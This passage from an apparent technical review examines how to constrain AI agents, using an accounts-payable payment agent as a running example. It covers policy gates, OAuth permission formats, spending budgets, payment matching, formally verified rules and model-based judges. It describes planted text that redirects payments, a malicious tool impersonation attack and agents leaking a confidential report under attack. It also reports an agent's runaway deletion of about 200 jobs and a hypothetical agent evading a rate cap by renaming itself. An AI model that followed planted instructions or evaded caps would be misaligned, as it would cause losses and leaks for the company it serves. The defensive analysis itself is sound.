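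Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified the malicious tools without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Handwritten rules based on that knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

### Cedar policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a similar gate for AgentCore, its service for running agents. The gate became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the policy would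 always refuse.

A Cedar rule can combine facts from a signed identity token, which the model can't alter, with values the model supplies. In one of AWS's examples, a customer gets a bulk discount only with platinum status and an order of at least 50 items that includes no limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from the token. The model supplies the quantity and product types, and the rule restricts which values it may use.

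According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary Cedar rule at the gateway can use only the caller's identity and the parameters of the current call, not data from the accounting system. The accounts-payable office could most simply enforce its supplier list by writing all 40 account numbers into the rule and editing it whenever a supplier joins or changes banks. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) introduces rules, such as the lookup rule above, that can also refer to earlier events in the session. With a lookup tool for supplier records, the office could keep the account numbers in those records instead of in the policy.

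AWS bases its case for Cedar on the language's design and on worked examples, not on attack tests like Progent's. Cedar has no loops, so checks finish quickly, and other software can analyse a whole set of rules mathematically. This analysis matters most for the effort of writing rules.

### Naming a single payment in OAuth

A narrow permission is more useful if different companies' systems can read it. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, traditionally describes permissions with short labels called scopes, such as one for read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a structured format that can name one action on one resource. Its example is a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a specific account number. The authorization server, which issues permissions, asks the user to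 consent to those details and ties the resulting token to them. It must reject any request with unknown fields, invalid values or missing required fields.

The accounts-payable agent could request a token for $110 to one supplier's account for one invoice, which would be much narrower than AgentCap's token. But if the agent copied the details from a forged invoice, the token would still authorise payment to the thief's account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* says that the format does not determine what a user may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the system that receives the request has to enforce it.

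The format also makes it possible to request too much access by mistake. A single entry that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so a program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. Because each service defines its own fields, there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. Progent can make that comparison because all its rules use one language.

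Agents face a further difficulty when they connect to services their builders didn't plan for. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes the format as well suited to agents that change things, but notes that programs have no standard way to discover which fields a service expects. Zehavi (2026) proposes one in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a draft from August. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a common way to send a tool call's parameters to a separate policy service before the tool runs. All three are drafts, so a company that wants narrow permissions across several suppliers' systems would still have to work out much of the detail itself.

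### Values that a rule can't judge

Critics object that schemas check form but not meaning. A thief's account number has the right number of digits, and an invented invoice number can have the same format as a real one. Advocates reply that lists, lookups and provenance checks test more than form. These checks work when the company already has a trustworthy record of the correct values, as it does for its suppliers' accounts. But the gate often doesn't have access to the records that show whether an invoice is genuine and still unpaid, so that check is better left to the system that receives the payment.

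Free text is harder to restrict. A payment notice can contain 39 other suppliers' bank details and still be valid text. The best solution for the accounts-payable office is probably to stop the model from writing the notice. A tool that accepts only an invoice number could fill in a fixed template from the payment record, so the model would have no field in which to put the stolen data. This works because payment notices are all alike. An agent that writes software or searches a database can't work from a template, because the parameter is a program or a query. It is very hard to write a pattern that recognises harmful programs without blocking useful ones.

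AWS offers a partial remedy for messages with a rule that refuses a call if a detector finds sensitive information, such as an account number, in the text. This would probably catch the suppliers' bank details but not their prices. A detector can also miss things, so the rule loses some of the certainty that made parameter rules attractive. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that only change an agent's text output from Progent's scope, and Progent does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen. They suggest a future policy could confine clicks to one region of the screen, though one region can contain both a "save" and a "delete" button.

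### The cost of writing rules

Narrow rules are easy to write incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "$500 or less" but implements this with a rule for amounts below 500, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error would do little harm in practice, but it occurs in a short example from the company that makes the product.

Other errors come from conflicting rules. In an AWS example, one rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, so gold customers can't get any refund. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed their own customer service agent policy, which had only eight permissions, and found that no agent could ever use the permission to delete a customer because its prerequisite conflicted with another rule.

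Automated analysis can detect errors like these and show what an edit changes. In another AWS example, a rule denies the bulk discount on limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition so that the denial applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter. AWS's analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

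AWS also lets administrators describe a policy in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and parameters, and flags rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks would not catch a limit of $5,000 where the manager meant $500, because a rule with the wrong amount is still valid and consistent. AWS warns that the descriptions must be clear and unambiguous.

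Even a correct rule can block legitimate work. The accounts-payable rule would block a genuine invoice for $620 and any invoice from a new supplier. AWS lets customers run a policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so the office could test its rule on a few weeks of real payments before enforcing it. The test should reveal if the ceiling is too low, but it gives little warning if the ceiling is too high. Having a model write the rules saves labour, but those rules can also block legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated rules blocked legitimate values in their tests.

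It is hard to say which approach strikes the best balance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that proposals such as Progent are difficult to compare because the field has no shared formal basis for them. Small gaps between published scores are also hard to interpret, because the proposals differ in who writes the rules and how much the writers know about the tasks.

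### Hostile text and model-written rules

Planted text that misleads an agent can also mislead a model that writes rules for it. Progent therefore requires approval for any update that expands the policy. It reports that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that approval would burden users little.

That figure is a poor guide for the accounts-payable agent. When the manager asks it to pay today's invoices, the model writes the first policy without information about the recipients. If the policy allows any recipient, planted text can redirect a payment without getting the policy loosened first. The model could instead allow no recipients and propose an expansion for each invoice, but then somebody has to approve about 20 expansions a day, almost one for every payment.

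A fixed company rule avoids this dilemma. Progent supports handwritten policies that apply to every task and that the gate checks before the model's rules. If the company forbids payments to any account outside its supplier list, no rule the model writes can override the ban. But Progent also treats a match with a fixed "allow" rule as final. If the company instead wrote a rule allowing payments to listed suppliers, the gate would approve those payments without checking the model's rules, including any that excluded disputed invoices. The model's rules are therefore most useful for narrowing permissions within limits that a person has set.

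### Cheating within the rule

A listed supplier can bill $150 for goods worth $110, or bill for goods it never delivered, and the payment still goes to an approved account, is less than $500 and has an invoice number attached. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the least privilege needed for the task, such as a seller manipulating an agent into preferring its product to other valid options.

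The company could narrow the rule further by giving each supplier its own ceiling, based on what it normally charges, or by requiring each invoice to match an order that an employee has placed. Each refinement prevents some of the remaining fraud, but it also adds a record that someone must keep accurate and may cause more genuine bills to be refused. A supplier could still split a $2,000 overcharge into five $400 invoices and stay under the $500 limit, because the limit applies to each payment separately.

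## Limiting how much and how fast

Advocates of quantity limits assume that some misuse will pass every check on individual actions, so they cap in advance how much can occur. A limit on total spending counts a supplier's five $400 invoices together, even though each would pass a $500 limit on single payments. The cap works without anyone identifying which payments are bad, and it covers an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks.

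Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, describes one such mistake. He works at the AI company Anthropic, on the team that maintains its systems for testing and merging code. A cleanup agent listed computing jobs it took to be obsolete and prepared to delete them. One stage produced an empty result, which left the command without a filter, so it matched every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's credentials, which allowed every deletion.

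Taking away the permission to delete would have prevented this, but a person would then have to make every legitimate deletion. Malhotra argues that a yes-or-no permission allows only those two outcomes. He proposes giving agents budgets that set how much they may do, how quickly, what they can undo themselves and who will notice. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace, a separate area of the computing cluster. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs. He didn't test this, but the estimate needs little support, because a cap limits deletions however wrong the agent's filter is.

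### Rate limits, budgets, expiry and automatic stops

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a period, and the allowance returns as time passes. A budget caps the total money, calls or records the agent can use under one grant. Once the agent has used it up, a person or system has to issue a new grant. Expiry ends a grant at a set time, however much of it the agent has used. An automatic stop halts the agent when a stated condition is met, such as an unusual number of payments to one supplier.

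Each of these controls leaves a different gap. A rate limit lets misuse continue indefinitely at the permitted pace. A budget doesn't limit speed, so an agent can spend all of it in a second. Expiry limits time but not quantity. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a proposed identity protocol for agents, prefers tokens that last less than an hour to revoking them, but at the cleanup agent's pace, an hour would be long enough for 8,000 deletions. An automatic stop responds only to warning signs that someone specified beforehand.

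### The most an agent can pay out in a day

A common kind of rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* credits and gains *r* credits per hour until it is full. Engineers call the credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the signed tokens that carry permissions. Each call uses one credit, and the gate refuses calls while the bucket is empty. Over *t* hours, the number of calls *N* therefore satisfies

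N(t) ≤ b + rt

The bucket starts with at most *b* credits and gains at most *rt* more, and the agent can't use credits that aren't there.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a bucket of 5 credits that refills at 2 an hour, along with the $500 limit on each payment. An attacker takes control, and the company discovers it 24 hours later. The agent could have made 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 payments, worth up to $26,500. Even at two payments an hour, the total is more than half of the $48,400 in the account, because the bucket refills all night.

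A daily budget of $2,500 greatly reduces the loss. The agent can pay out at most $2,500 if the 24 hours fall within one budget day, but up to $5,000 if they span a reset, because it can spend one budget just before midnight and another just after. A rolling limit, which counts everything paid in the previous 24 hours, would prevent this.

| Limit, in addition to $500 per payment | Most the agent can pay out in 24 hours |
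|---|---|
| None | $48,400, the whole balance |
| Bucket of 5, refilling at 2 an hour | $26,500 |
| $2,500 daily budget, no reset in the period | $2,500 |
| $2,500 daily budget, one reset in the period | $5,000 |

The budget does better mainly because it limits the total amount spent. At the usual $110 each, 53 payments would total only $5,830. A limit on the number of payments has to allow many small bills, and an attacker can use each allowed payment to send $500.

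A daily budget would also interrupt the 50 repeated payments of $110 to one supplier, but only after 22 of them, totaling $2,420, had gone through. A weekly budget for each supplier would catch them sooner. The average supplier bills the company $275 a week, so the company might set the limit at $500. The gate would then refuse the fifth $110 payment to the same supplier, and the second of the five $400 invoices. However, suppliers differ, so someone would have to set and revise 40 separate limits.

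### A signed ceiling is not a shared balance

These sums are right only if a single count covers everything the agent spends. Writing "$2,500" into a signed token doesn't create that count. The signature proves that the company granted the amount, but the token doesn't change when the agent spends the money. In the same way, a clerk could show photocopies of one letter of authority to several shops, and each shop would find the letter genuine.

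Prakash's protocol explicitly works this way. A token's budget is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The service that receives the token doesn't add up past spending. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents. As with call budgets in AgentCap, three workers that each receive a $2,500 token can spend $7,500 between them.

Copies of the gate cause the same problem. A company may run two so that payments continue when one fails. If both read a stored balance of $500 at the same moment, each can approve a $500 payment. The error may not show up later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two disconnected copies can each reduce a balance of one to zero and then merge their records into a balance of zero, which looks correct even though the agent has acted twice.

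Retries can make the count wrong even with a single copy. If a payment request times out and the gate returns the $110 to the budget, the agent can spend that $110 again, although the original payment may still go through.

The count also has to be tied to an identity that the agent can't change. Otherwise, in Malhotra's example, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can get a fresh one by calling itself "Sachin two". In his team's design, a proxy outside the agent attaches the agent's identity to every outgoing call, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity.

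Agents do exceed their budgets in practice. Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems. These overruns were in the cost of running language models rather than in payments to suppliers, so they don't show how often agents overspend from a company's bank account.

### Reserving, admitting and reconciling a payment

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, a draft from September, combines a signed grant with a shared record of how much of it remains. The sample grant gives a purchasing agent $2,500 for 24 hours, which would suit the accounts-payable agent too. Every gate that accepts the grant must use the same store, a database that calculates

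remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Suppose the store shows $2,000 consumed and $300 reserved for payments about to go out, which leaves $200. The agent now asks to pay a $110 invoice.

The gate first reserves the money by sending the store the amount, a fingerprint of the exact payment and a new operation number. The store checks that the grant is valid and has not been revoked, that the operation number has not been used before under this grant, and that $110 is no more than the remaining $200. It then raises the reserved amount to $410, which leaves $90. The store does all this in one indivisible step, so if another copy of the gate requests $110 at the same moment, the store handles the requests in turn and rejects the later one.

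The store then has to admit the payment. Immediately before the gate contacts the bank, the store checks again for revocation and confirms that the reservation has not expired. It moves the $110 from reserved to consumed before the gate sends the payment. If the gate crashes between those two steps, the record shows $110 as spent even though it never left the account. If the order were reversed, a crash could leave a payment missing from the record.

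Afterwards, the gate reconciles the record with what happened. If the bank confirms the payment, the store marks it as executed and deducts nothing more. If no answer comes, the store marks the outcome as unknown and the $110 stays consumed, because the bank may have made the payment and lost the reply. Releasing the $110 in that case would let the agent spend it twice. The store releases a reservation only if it can prove that the payment never went to the bank, for example because the deadline passed with no record of admission.

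This rule can delay payments when the bank has a fault. If 22 payments of $110 time out, the store counts $2,420 as spent even if no supplier received anything, and the remaining bills wait for a new grant. Schrock accepts this because a delayed payment does less harm than letting an agent spend the same authority twice.

The operation number stops the gate from carrying out the same request twice, but the agent can still make a new request to pay the same invoice. Schrock leaves the company to check for that. The protocol also can't prevent double spending across separate stores or while a gate is offline. A valid grant doesn't show that a person approved any particular payment, and Schrock doesn't claim that an authorised action was safe, lawful or successful.

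The draft is a work in progress by one author, submitted to the IETF as an individual submission. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 13 March 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has a prototype that lacks several fields the draft requires. The prototype checks for revocation when it reserves money but not yet when it admits a payment, so a manager who revoked the grant between those steps would not stop the payment. Only Schrock's own team has tested the prototype, and there is no independent implementation or record of use in production. The draft's reasoning about unknown outcomes is sound regardless, but there is little evidence yet of how the whole protocol performs.

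### Dividing a budget among agents

Under Schrock's rules, when an agent gives part of its budget to another agent, that part counts as spent. If the accounts-payable agent gives $800 to each of three workers, the store deducts $2,400 from the agent's $2,500 budget before the workers can use their grants. Attenuation, by contrast, only ensures that no worker's ceiling exceeds its parent's. If the store deducts $800 and then fails to register the worker, the money stays deducted until someone resolves the discrepancy.

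Zhu and Wang consider agents that keep their records in separate stores and may crash or lose contact. In their example, a grant covers two paid actions, and a coordinator gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its share. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as crashed and returns A's share to the pool. B spends that share too, and then A's payment completes. The workers have made three payments on a grant for two, even though each division of the budget added up to the correct total.

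To prevent this, their protocol keeps each unit of budget in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit is in transit while it moves between agents. It goes into quarantine just before the software sends a request and stays there while the outcome is unknown. It becomes committed once a receipt confirms that it was spent. An administrator can forfeit a unit if nobody can establish what happened. A timeout never makes a quarantined unit available again. It becomes available only with a receipt showing that the action used less than the reserved amount, or with proof that the receiving system never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives late.

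No protocol can avoid every drawback of this caution. Two offices might lose contact when their shared budget has one payment left. If each office must be able to approve a payment on its own, it will approve one whether or not the other already has, because it can't tell the difference. Two requests can then lead to two payments, which exceed the budget. Zhu and Wang conclude that the offices have to divide the budget in advance, and one may run out while the other still has money.

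Zhu and Wang exhaustively searched a small model with two units and two agents and found no violations in its 16,592 states. All 18 scripted sequences of failures also passed, including one in which a payment completed late. They then ran ten cases on a working prototype with separate databases for the budget and the receiving system, and killed processes nine times at awkward moments. A separate checking program found no overspending. When they deliberately weakened the rules in two ways, the tests caught both changes. A version that refunded after timeouts overspent, and another that accepted out-of-date certificates when merging budgets ended up with eight claims on four units.

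The weakened versions make the clean results more convincing, because they show that the tests could detect the relevant errors. However, the working prototype didn't include transfers between stores or the merging of budgets, which are central to delegation. Zhu and Wang checked merging only in a model with 21 states. The tests also used scripted requests instead of language models and didn't involve a real payment provider.

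The mathematical proof covers more cases than the tests, but it holds only if the agent has no other route to the receiving system and that system recognises repeated requests, reports what happened to each one and enforces a maximum charge. If a provider reveals its price only after a request, no budget software can guarantee a limit on the total. Each grant also has its own budget, so a company that issues $2,500 to each of two runs has authorised $5,000.

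### Harm that a limit doesn't cap

Any quantity limit above zero allows at least one action, and one may be enough to do the damage. An agent limited to ten deletions an hour can still delete the only copy of a company's accounts. Malhotra therefore wants another person to approve actions that the agent can't reverse.

A cap on emails does little against the leak of suppliers' details. Halving the number of stolen payments halves the loss, but the first email containing the other 39 suppliers' prices and bank details does most of the harm, and 20 more to the same recipient add little. The company needs to send about 20 payment notices a day, so any workable cap allows that first email.

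Counting records instead of emails would work better if the agent could release details only through a tool that handled one supplier at a time. Zhu and Wang allow a budget to count disclosures to a particular recipient, but the gate must then recognise a disclosure, which is difficult in free text. Where even one leaked record is unacceptable, the only useful budget is zero, which amounts to a ban.

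Patient attackers can also stay below the limit. Genuine bills take about $2,200 of the $2,500 daily budget, which leaves about $300. A dishonest supplier could submit two false $110 invoices each day without any being refused, and over 22 working days they would cost the company $4,840. A smaller budget would leave the supplier less room but would block more genuine bills.

An attacker can also do harm by using up the limit. If an agent spends the whole $2,500 on false invoices at nine in the morning, nothing is left for real suppliers until the next day. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a compromised worker can waste its own share like this, and they recommend adding caps on each worker and having a person attend to large or long-lasting quarantines.

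### Busy days

Legitimate work doesn't arrive evenly. If all 20 of the day's invoices are waiting at 9:00, the agent with a bucket of 5 pays five immediately and needs until 16:30 to finish the rest. If 60 invoices, worth $6,600, arrived on the last day of the month, the bucket would spread them over more than 27 hours, and the $2,500 budget would delay the last of them until the third day.

Better settings can reduce the delay. The capacity *b* determines how many actions the agent can take in a burst, and the refill rate *r* determines how many it can take over a long period. A bucket of 20 that refills at 1 an hour would let the agent pay an ordinary day's invoices immediately and would lower the worst case over 24 hours from 53 payments to 44, or $22,000.

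No single setting works for both an ordinary day and the end of the month. Raising the daily budget to $6,600 would clear the busy day's invoices, but it would also let an attacker take that much on any ordinary day. The company could instead raise the budget only on the one day a month when someone expects the extra bills. Malhotra describes a similar exception for deletions. People can bypass the hourly cap, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

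### Time to notice

A rate limit reduces the loss only if somebody stops the agent. If the agent can make 2 payments an hour of up to $500 each, every hour of delay can cost another $1,000. If the company notices after one hour, it loses at most $3,500. If an attacker takes control at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday, the agent can empty the $48,400 account with its 97th payment by 15:00 on Sunday.

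The daily budget would renew on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so it would limit the loss to $10,000 by Monday morning. Expiry would limit it to Friday's $2,500 if the grant ended that night and a manager had to issue the next one. The manager would still have to check Friday's payments before renewing the grant, or the delay would achieve little.

Malhotra recommends alerts based on totals, to warn people rather than block the agent. His team counted the investigations an agent opened each hour into failed software tests. One morning the count rose far above normal, which triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable alone, but dozens of the failures came from one fault in the infrastructure. A limit on each investigation's content would not have revealed the problem. The team then instructed the agent to look for shared causes first, and it opened fewer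 redundant investigations. Malhotra adds that an alert is useless unless it reaches someone who can respond.

An automatic stop can act before that person arrives. Schrock's draft includes an optional freeze, which blocks new reservations and payments that the store has reserved but not yet admitted. An automated detector may have permission to impose a freeze but not to lift one, so an attacker who controls the detector can't use it to restart payments. The freeze can't recall a payment that has already gone to the bank. A false alarm also halts every supplier's payment until someone with the authority to lift the freeze responds.

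## Checks by the system that receives the action

A budget record can show that the agent has spent $2,000 today, but not whether the company owed the money. The company's payment system, which receives the agent's requests and passes instructions to the bank, can check this because it holds records of orders, deliveries and every earlier payment. The main reason to let the receiving system make the final decision is that a permission issued in the morning can't include facts that change by the afternoon.

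*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for systems that receive requests from agents. It treats an agent as an unreliable caller that may pick the wrong tool, enter the wrong values, follow planted instructions or repeat a request without warning. The receiving system therefore refuses anything its own rules don't explicitly allow. It must also determine for itself whose data a request concerns. If an agent working for one company puts another company's ID number in a request, the system must not treat that number as proof that the agent may access the other company's data.

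### Genuine permissions and acceptable payments

A signed token can be genuine even when an agent is using it to pay a bill that has already been paid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, note that proving an agent's identity, or that a user delegated a power to it, may be necessary but doesn't establish that a particular request is authorised.

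*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a user has authorised from evidence about the world. In its example, a customer sets a limit of $100 for a flight, and the airline then quotes $120. The quote is current, but the customer hasn't authorised it. The customer can raise the limit but can't change the quote or override the airline's business rules. The software therefore blocks a booking that breaks a business rule, and if a fact or an approval is missing, it requests only what is missing. Likewise, a manager in the accounts-payable office can authorise a payment but can't change the fact that an order hasn't been delivered.

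The facts needed to check an action are often spread over several systems. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for a decision that draws on approvals, the current state of a resource and other inputs held in separate stores. A company may have to connect its purchasing, warehouse and payment records before it can use any of them to check an action.

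### Matching a payment against the company's records

Suppose an employee orders 10 boxes of paper at $11 each, for a total of $110. The warehouse records what arrives, and the supplier sends an invoice. When the agent asks to pay it, the payment system takes the price from the order, the quantity from the order and delivery records, and the amount already paid from its own history. The most it will pay is

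price × min(quantity ordered, quantity delivered) − amount already paid

Accountants call this comparison a three-way match and have long made it by hand. The check blocks several requests that satisfy the earlier parameter rule, which required a listed supplier, an amount of up to $500 and an invoice number.

| Request from the agent | Parameter rule | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| $110 for 10 boxes | Allows | Pays |
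| $150 for the same 10 boxes | Allows | Refuses, because it is $40 too much |
| $110 when only 8 boxes arrived | Allows | Refuses, because the most payable is $88 |
| $110 for an order already paid | Allows | Refuses, because nothing is owed |
| $400 for goods nobody ordered | Allows | Refuses, because there is no order |

Of the 50 repeated payments of $110, only the first would go through. Changing the invoice number wouldn't get the others through, because the sum depends on what the company has paid towards the order. The payment system keeps its history between runs, so it also catches a duplicate that arrives a week later, which a monitor of a single run can miss.

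OpenPort attaches a key to each request to change something, which works like the operation number in Schrock's draft. The key stops a resent request from running twice, but it does not stop a new request to pay the same invoice, so the payment system still has to compare the payment orders.

The payment system can also take the supplier's account number from its own records and ignore any number in the request, so the agent only has to name the invoice. If the records are right, an attacker who completely controls the model can make the company pay its bills early, but can't make it pay anyone it doesn't owe. With a limit on action type alone, the same attacker could take the whole $48,400.

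The match depends on records such as purchase orders and delivery notes, which rent and electricity bills usually don't have. A warehouse that records deliveries late will delay payments to honest suppliers, and an employee who signs for goods that never arrived can defeat the check. The payment system also can't block a disputed invoice unless someone has recorded the dispute.

The match does not stop the email containing 39 suppliers' prices and bank details. The mail server that receives this email can confirm that the sender may send mail and that the address exists, but it has no record of which prices each supplier may see.

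### Changes between the check and the payment

A correct check can go out of date. Suppose the payment system confirms on Monday that an invoice is unpaid and holds the payment for a manager's approval. On Tuesday, a clerk pays the invoice by hand. If the manager approves the waiting payment on Wednesday and the system doesn't check again, the supplier gets paid twice.

OpenPort includes an optional safeguard for this. The receiving system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the relevant records at the first check and again immediately before acting, and refuses if the two differ. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) puts a similar hash in the token, so that nobody can use the token for the original action once the records have changed. Both methods detect changes only in the records that the hash covers. If the hash covered the order but not the payment history, the system would not detect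 the clerk's payment.

### Fixed rules over recorded state in Agenra

Purchase-order matching is one fixed rule. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) provides a language for writing many such rules and a program that enforces them. The program checks each call inside the application before a tool runs, so it is a gate in front of the receiving service. But its checks use recorded state, as a downstream verifier's do, and it shows what fixed rules can achieve with good records.

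The main example is an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. It works as follows:

1. The application installs the rules before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads can change them.
2. The agent reads the report. Agenra stores it with the label "Confidential" and gives the agent a handle, which is a reference to the stored value.
3. The agent passes the handle to an approved tool that extracts the public fields. The result gets the label "Public", and the original stays "Confidential".
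4. A designated directory supplies Alice's address. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra stops accepting either one for the rest of the task.
5. The agent proposes the email by naming the handles for the text and the address. Agenra retrieves the stored values and checks the text's label, the tool that produced it, the address and the number of sends remaining.
6. Agenra deducts the send before the mail tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts.

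Because the agent names handles, it can't claim to be sending the summary while sending the full report. A combined value takes the most restrictive label among its inputs, so combining values doesn't get around the labels. The accounts-payable office could use the same approach to stop the leak that purchase-order matching misses, by labeling suppliers' prices "Confidential" and accepting a payment notice only from an approved template tool. The record of where each value came from can also help human reviewers, as the next section explains.

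### What Agenra's proofs cover

The core of Agenra is written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical proof. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove properties of the functions that make the live decisions. Each proof relies on assumptions that the company must satisfy.

| What the proofs establish | What they assume |
|---|---|
| The agent never uses a permission more often than its limit | Every relevant call passes through Agenra, one at a time |
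| Any looked-up address in use came from the designated directory | The directory's address is correct |
| A value came from the tool that the rule names | The application declares everything the tool reads |
| For some kinds of operation, confidential data reaches a public email only through an approved tool | The labels are correct, and the approved tool removes every secret |

The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the Lean core, so a bug there could undermine every proof.

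Other proofs concern changes to the rules. Widening a permission can unexpectedly block legitimate work as well as allow duplicate payments. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to supplier B, and the next allows a single payment to supplier A. A manager widens the first to cover either supplier. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent pays A first, that payment uses the widened permission. A payment to B then fails because the remaining permission covers only A, but the agent can pay A a second time.

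Agenra can check whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the 51 changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the check would succeed on changes that companies make. A change that passes the check can also still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence of calls, but it also lets the agent send the report twice.

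Agenra can check every sequence of modelled events up to a chosen length for forbidden sequences. In a small model of supplier payments, it searched up to four events in less than a tenth of a second. It found no violation under the original permissions but found one after they were widened. The search quickly slows as the number of events grows. In the report example, it took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight.

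### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Fixed rules can't enforce a requirement that the policy omits. Agenra's first policy for the report required the email's text to be public, but didn't require it to come from the approved tool. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their agent trials, this policy allowed five emails to Alice whose text came from another source. After they added a rule that the text had to come from the approved tool, the policy rejected all five.

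The new rule left another gap. It checked which tool produced the text but not what went into the tool, so an agent could run the approved tool on material from an attacker and send Alice the result. One more rule closed that gap. People found both omissions by thinking about the task. The proofs couldn't have revealed them, because Agenra was correctly enforcing the policy it had.

The attack tests don't show that the proofs added any security. Without a guard, an agent using the Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one using Hermes did so in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither sent it, but a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand also stopped every attempt. Neither guard helped the agents send the right email instead. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of 20 tasks and the Hermes agent 10, with or without a guard.

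### A language model as the judge

A second model can apply requirements that nobody has turned into a rule. For example, the accounts-payable office may have no policy against showing one supplier another's prices, but a model that reads the outgoing notice could still recognise the disclosure as a problem.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built such a judge after noticing that models often take actions they would call dangerous if asked. They collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent did something risky, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a one- or two-sentence description of the action, and in 60% to 88% of cases when they read the full record of the run. They behaved safely in at most 26% of cases when they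 acted as the agent themselves.

The judge uses both gaps. Before an action runs, an "abstractor" summarises the situation in general terms, and a "verifier" then decides whether the action is risky. If it is, the agent receives a criticism and tries again. In one example about sharing financial data, the verifier objected to the date range when it had no summary. With one, it identified the real problem, that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent. The agent, the abstractor and the verifier all used the same model.

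| Model | Safe runs with no safety instructions | With safety instructions | With verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The judge helped, although telling the agent to be careful accounted for most of DeepSeek-R1's improvement. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Another language model graded the runs, and it may miss some of the same problems the judge misses.

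The larger problem is that every test case was risky, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate. A judge that objected to everything would have scored 100% at recognising risk. Tang and colleagues also scored the agents' helpfulness from 0 to 3, and the judge made little difference for most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.52 with safety instructions and 1.45 with the judge. These scores are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show how often the judge would interrupt ordinary work.

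False alarms matter because fraud is rare. Suppose 1 invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a judge stops 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of genuine ones. For every 1,000 invoices, it would stop about 50 genuine payments and, on average, 0.9 fraudulent ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. At 20 invoices a day, it would delay payment to about one honest supplier daily.

### Judging each step in PolicyGuide

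Giving a model judge a narrower question can make it more reliable. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to convert a company's written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Each step has a condition that the conversation must satisfy. Every time the customer writes, a verifier model starts from the last recorded step, moves forward through the steps whose conditions are met, and sends the agent instructions for the first step whose condition is not met.

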